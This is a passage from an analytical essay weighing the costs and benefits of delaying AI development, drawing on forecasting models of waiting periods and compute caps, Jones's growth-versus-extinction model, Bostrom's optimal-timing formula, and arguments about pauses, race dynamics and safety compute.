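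Counting years of life instead of lives favors delay, because many of the people who die in a given year are old, while extinction would also kill children. If AI would give each person it saved 10 more years, and extinction would take 40 years from each person, the delay in the starting case would save 640 million years of life and lose 60 million.

### One campaign's share

These figures assume that the delay happens, but a single campaign should be credited only with the amount it adds to the chance of a delay. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the outcome is open, and that the campaign would then raise the chance of a one-year delay by 0.1 percentage points. The campaign would then have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being decisive. In the starting case, it would save 1,000 lives on average.

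Suppose the campaign costs $2 million. The best global health charities need roughly $5,000 to save a life, so the same money could have saved about 400 people. Subtracting those leaves an expected payoff of 600 lives, before accounting for any backfire. A 1 in 23,000 chance that the campaign instead puts a less careful developer in the lead, with a loss of 14 million lives, would cancel that payoff.

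A campaigner needs reason to think that her small chance of doing enormous good is clearly larger than her chance of doing enormous harm. This is much harder to show when both chances are too small to measure.

The timing of a campaign also affects its chance of being decisive. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) thinks superintelligence may arrive around early 2028 if nobody slows it, and that most nontechnical AI safety work won't have an effect soon enough. Jurkovic recommends persuading the AI companies directly, lobbying California for a law or executive order, or preparing to lobby Washington after an accident about ten times worse than the Hugging Face attack. This advice depends heavily on the forecast. If Ege Erdil's median date of 2040 for full automation is closer, a campaign that needs five years to change public opinion could still matter, and a rushed one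 might waste an opportunity.

### How much delay can real measures buy?

No measure that an AI company had adopted by December 2026 would cause a delay of anything close to a year. The AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, modeled Anthropic's latest steps and the rule that Amodei proposed for the whole industry. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that postponing pretraining by six weeks while the rest of Anthropic's research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2–3 days. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

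A waiting period has a larger effect. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait before using a new model in research, and Amodei's rule would extend this to 60–90 days. Lifland gives the effect on two milestones: a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which is as good as the best people at AI research and can fully automate it, and a top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which can automate nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026) separately ran the same group's model to find the effect on superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

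| Waiting period | Delay to SAR | Delay to TED-AI | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days, throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

Takeoff is the period in which AI increasingly speeds up its own development. The first row shows what would happen if Anthropic kept its wait throughout. The later milestones slip by more than the wait because each late model also delays its successors. But Gould and Bostock explain that the effect remains modest because researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. They conclude that Amodei's proposals wouldn't provide the extra year or two he hopes for.

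Several assumptions lie behind these numbers:

- The 60–90 day rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Lifland calls this generous.
- Without a deliberate slowdown, SAR will probably arrive during 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their forecasts forward after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.
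- The amount of compute grows on a fixed schedule, about 180 percent a year, however fast AI improves.
- AI gets better at "research taste", the judgment needed to choose good experiments, at a steady rate for each unit of progress.

The last assumption makes a large difference to the forecast date. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant of the model in which AI learns more slowly to judge whether a result has real value outside the laboratory. TED-AI arrives in February 2029 in this variant, but 20 months earlier, in June 2027, with the AI Futures Project's faster rate of learning. An error in the date doesn't necessarily produce an equal error in the delay, since the same mistake affects the forecasts with and without the rule. But a waiting period works by keeping the newest AI's help from researchers, so the delay should be shorter if that help is less valuable than the model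 assumes.

If the benefits of a delay were proportional to its length, each day in the starting case above would save about 27,000 lives on average, so even 2–3 days would be worthwhile. But safety researchers can do little with two extra days, and a delay that small would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary delays in building a model. Lifland sees more value in practicing the technique before a longer delay becomes necessary.

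Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a stronger measure, a 15 percent cap on the share of compute that companies can use to make AI more capable. Companies would disclose how they use their compute, and an auditor would check the figures. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent a catastrophe, and that governments should therefore use it to negotiate something more durable. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, consider caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has more effect later.

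### Growth against existential risk

Economists have asked how much danger a society should accept in return for the wealth that AI might bring. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts with an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year and carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. It is worth running for another year as long as:

yearly risk × value of a year of life < yearly growth

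Jones values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, or six times what that person consumes in a year. If the yearly risk is 1 percent, multiplying it by six gives 6 percent, which is below the 10 percent threshold, so the AI is worth running. If the risk is 2 percent, the result is 12 percent, and it is best to shut the AI down immediately.

As people get richer, they value their lives more relative to extra consumption, so at some point the gamble stops being worthwhile. That point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a coefficient of risk aversion, γ. If γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption always adds the same amount to their well-being. With a yearly extinction risk of 1 percent, society should then run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a 1 in 3 chance of extinction. If γ is 2, extra consumption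 loses its value much faster, and society should stop after four and a half years, having become 57 percent richer at a 4 percent risk of extinction.

In a second version of the model, people take a single risk when they adopt the AI. The table shows the highest risk worth taking. In the last two columns, AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10 percent growth | Infinite consumption | 10 percent growth, longer lives | Infinite consumption, longer lives |
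|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

When γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because people who value survival highly enough to fear extinction also value not dying of cancer. The economic case for developing AI quickly therefore depends mainly on medical advances, and a forecaster who expects AI to make people rich but not much healthier should be far more cautious.

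Giving more weight to the future lowers the highest acceptable risk if AI brings no health gains. But if AI also reduces the death rate, the acceptable risk can exceed 90 percent, because every later generation would benefit too. Jones also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and counting it as worse would lower every figure in the table.

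Jones doesn't model safety spending, and notes that it may be best to wait until further work can no longer reduce the risk. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to include pauses. In August 2025 Houlden reported a coding error in the original results, and with the corrected code, some pause was best in certain cases. Policy should not rest on this analysis alone, because its answer is so sensitive to the details.

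### When to build superintelligence

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Everyone alive today will die without some radical advance in medicine. If people now have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence could keep them as healthy as 20-year-olds, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Building it immediately would lengthen the average life as long as:

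(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

That holds for any risk below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would drop to 33 percent.

These limits, like Jones's, compare having AI with never having it. Someone can accept a 20 percent risk as better than no superintelligence at all and still prefer to wait a year if that would lower the risk to 18 percent, just as a patient who needs surgery may wait for a better surgeon. Bostrom therefore also works out how long to wait. In the simplest version of that model, the best delay is:

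t = (1/r) × ln[p(m<sub>0</sub> + r) / (m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>)]

Here p is the risk of extinction if people launch superintelligence now, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. m<sub>0</sub> and m<sub>1</sub> are the death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. Roughly, people should keep waiting while a year of safety work lowers the risk by more than the share of people who would die that year.

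Bostrom turns a life expectancy of 40 years into a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year. This simplifies the calculation, but 60 million deaths a year among 8 billion people is a rate of only 0.75 percent. The higher rate puts too many deaths in the near future, which makes waiting look more harmful than it is. The next table applies the formula with each rate.

| Risk if launched now | Yearly reduction in that risk | Best delay at a 2.5% death rate | Best delay at a 0.75% death rate |
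|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | A tenth | None | None |
| 5% | Half | 7 months | 2.4 years |
| 20% | A tenth | 8 months | 11 years |
| 20% | Half | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 50% | A tenth | 9.4 years | 20 years |
| 50% | Half | 3.9 years | 5.7 years |

The longest delays in the last column are somewhat too long, because the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age. Still, correcting the death rate alone changes the recommended delay for a 20 percent risk from months to around a decade. But if safety work hardly reduces the risk, waiting is pointless at either death rate unless the risk is very high.

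Bostrom also considers when a delay would do the most good. Safety researchers may make unusually fast progress in the weeks or months after AGI is built, because they can then test the real system and use its help instead of studying only its weaker predecessors. Bostrom therefore recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before deploying it widely. In a further model, developers don't know how dangerous their system is and must rely on imperfect periodic tests. The best policy is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing, with no date fixed in advance.

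This plan requires a developer to stop when the prize is closest and its rivals have the most reason to hurry. Bostrom acknowledges that a leading company can pause only for as long as its lead lasts, which at present is a few months. If AI speeds up AI research as much as Lifland and colleagues expect, those months could be the most dangerous. An earlier slowdown might achieve less per month, but it might be the only one that anyone can arrange.

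Old, sick or poor people have less to lose from gambling on superintelligence and less time to wait, so Bostrom thinks they should generally want it sooner. Jones finds that poorer people should accept more risk in return for higher consumption. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore shorten the delay. But neither analysis shows what these people actually want, and many of them care about grandchildren who would lose far more if the gamble failed.

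Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations, the largest omission in his analysis. An introductory note to an online copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says that the paper sets aside analysis from the standpoint of reducing extinction risk. In 2003 Bostrom found that if future people count, even a very long delay could be best as long as it made extinction less likely. The disagreement about timing is thus partly an ethical one, about whether preventing people from ever being born is a loss comparable to letting living people die.

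Barnett and colleagues make a less formal case against delay in their essay on inevitability. They expect the full automation of work to bring material abundance, extend billions of lives and perhaps eliminate chronic pain, so they conclude that people should hasten automation. But they weigh these gains only against the wish to keep human labor relevant, and don't discuss the risk of extinction. Their conclusion follows if that risk is negligible or if a delay wouldn't reduce it.

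If, as the founders argue, delaying AI would deprive billions of people of years of healthy life, then a campaign that changed its timing would have enormous effects. The founders and their opponents would then agree that V is large but disagree about whether it is positive or negative.

### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous value can produce absurd advice. In a 2009 story by Bostrom, an unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back a fantastic reward the next day. Pascal is almost certain that the mugger is lying, but the mugger keeps increasing the reward until, by Pascal's own arithmetic, it would be a mistake to refuse. A campaigner makes a similar argument by claiming that a one in a billion chance of saving trillions of future people justifies any expense.

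However, many worthwhile acts have tiny chances of success. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an American voter had, on average, a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. Anyone who ignored every chance below one in a million would therefore have stayed home. But voting isn't a case of Pascal's mugging, because voters together determine who wins.

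It matters which part of the formula is small. If d is tiny because thousands of people share the work, their contributions add up, and the group may have a good chance of success. But more campaigners don't help if o is tiny because the outcome is almost certainly fixed. Someone who puts o at 10 percent can justify a large movement without a principle about tiny probabilities. At one in a billion, they would need such a principle, and should also doubt that anyone can tell that probability from zero.

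The illustration of a one-year delay also works without counting trillions of future people. If we count only the 8 billion people alive today, reducing the risk by 0.2 percentage points still outweighs the 6 million deaths. The more an argument relies on a distant and enormous future, the more it resembles the mugger's.

### Effects nobody can foresee

An attempt to slow AI could have consequences that last for centuries, and nobody knows most of them. The philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished two kinds of ignorance in *Cluelessness* (2016). When people have no reason to expect the unknown effects to be good rather than bad, as when someone helps a stranger across the road, they can ignore those effects. In harder cases, there are serious reasons on both sides and no sensible way to weigh them.

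AI policy is a harder case. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways that a pause, or even a campaign for one, could do harm. For example:

- People might decide that an early pause was pointless and refuse to support a later one that they needed.
- If a pause exempted national security, development might move into military projects with less public oversight.
- Warnings that no disaster followed could discredit the people who gave them.
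- A temporary ban could become permanent, so that nobody ever got the benefits.
- Enforcement could require a control apparatus that made the world more totalitarian.

Each item has a plausible opposite, so adding more items to either list won't produce a reliable total. An early pause might teach governments how to carry out a better one, as Lifland hopes the 14-day wait will do for companies. Bostrom also notes that a failed campaign could increase funding for safety research.

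The effects of not intervening are also unknown, so this ignorance isn't a reason to leave AI alone. It does favor reversible measures and measures that would be useful in many different futures. Outside testing and audited figures on compute use would help a government that wants to slow AI, as well as one that needs to know whether it is safe to continue. A permanent ban on the research would depend much more on one view of the future being right.

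### What happens when a pause ends

If companies kept buying chips and improving algorithms during a pause in training larger models, they might catch up quickly once it ended. People would then have less time to adapt to each new level of capability.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a takeoff that lasts 18 months at full speed. In the model, a company that pauses has more compute when it reaches each later level. If a 12-month pause let the company work 1.5 times as fast afterward, the takeoff would last 12 months once it began and end in month 24 instead of month 18, a delay of only six months.

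Whether this would make the takeoff more dangerous depends on how the risk changes with speed. At a constant risk of 1 percent a month, an 18-month takeoff carries a total risk of about 16 percent and a 12-month takeoff about 11 percent, so the faster one would be safer because it ended sooner. It would be more dangerous if rushing raised the monthly risk above 1.5 percent. In the same model, safety research can continue during the pause, and what researchers learn reduces the danger at every later stage. A pause in which they learned a lot could therefore be worthwhile despite the catch-up.

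Governments could also reduce the leap after a pause by letting companies resume gradually, or by limiting the supply of chips during it. Pacing has a similar advantage. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks that halting AI and resuming in a worse position would be a blunder, but that choosing a speed and adjusting it as security and institutions improve is different.

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, has the opposite fear, that development might not resume for a long time. On this view, rapid progress depends on investors' enthusiasm, and a pause would probably turn into an AI winter, a long period with little funding. Both fears can't come true in the same way at the same time. A leap requires companies to keep accumulating chips, while a winter requires investors to stop paying for them. An advocate of a pause should say which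 of these is more likely and plan for it. For someone who thinks superintelligence is dangerous, of course, a winter might be a welcome result.

### Who gets ahead during a pause?

A pause may bind only the developers who were most willing to be careful. Suppose a careful company's AI would carry a 10 percent risk of disaster and a careless company's 20 percent, and the careless company has a 10 percent chance of building its AI first. The overall risk is 11 percent. If a pause reduced the careful company's risk to 9 percent, it would lower the overall risk as long as it didn't raise the careless company's chance of being first above about 18 percent.

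The main worry for the United States is China, which is perhaps seven to nine months behind. But slowing American companies would also slow their Chinese rivals. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that Chinese companies would have less capable American models to distill, and worse models and algorithms to steal. If a year's delay in the United States set China back six months, an eight-month lead would shrink to two months instead of disappearing.

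That still wouldn't allow a long delay. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, then try to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

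Bostrom considers a pause by the leading company relatively attractive because it ends by itself when a competitor catches up, though this also limits how long it can last. A government moratorium could last longer but might become permanent. An international ban would leave rivals fewer places to continue, if governments could enforce it. Longer pauses thus usually carry more of the dangers on Bostrom's list.

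### If the aim is safer or fairer AI

Many people want to change AI development without delaying it. They want companies to spend more on safety, or want workers and the public to get a larger share of the benefits. For them, the calculation can leave out most of the 6 million deaths in the illustration.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. If the company takes extra compute for safety research from its customers' share, new capabilities arrive on the same dates. In the baseline case, doing this early in the takeoff cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to 51 percent, or from 25 percent to 14 percent if the initial danger is smaller. Cutting capability research as well would lower the probability by less than one further percentage point.

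If the catastrophe meant extinction, lowering its probability from 25 to 14 percent would save 880 million of the people alive today, on average. Customers would get slower or more limited AI services as a result, and some of the work they lost might be medical research. But the starting probabilities and the effectiveness of safety research are both assumptions. If researchers don't know how to make superintelligence safe, more computers may not help them much.

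Making AI fairer is usually worth less than preventing extinction, but it is more likely to succeed. Suppose a state law that made data centers pay their full power costs would save households $200 million. If there is a 50% chance that legislators are open to persuasion, and a campaign would raise the law's chance of passing by 10 percentage points if they are, the campaign is worth $10 million on average. This estimate doesn't depend on tiny probabilities or assumptions about the distant future. Partial success also counts, since a law that covered half of the costs would still save households money.

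Most of the objections to delaying AI development are weaker for measures that let it continue. Companies that keep developing AI don't accumulate a backlog of unused chips, and a country that taxes its AI companies' profits to support displaced workers doesn't have to give up its lead. Expensive rules could still favor less careful rivals, though, and better safety techniques could encourage companies to take risks they would otherwise avoid. Some safety research also makes models more useful, which speeds up development.

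Safety research also can't always replace delay. Lifland doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI's help. If the necessary research takes ten years and the companies need only two to build the system, moving more compute to safety would narrow the gap, but development would still have to be delayed to close it.
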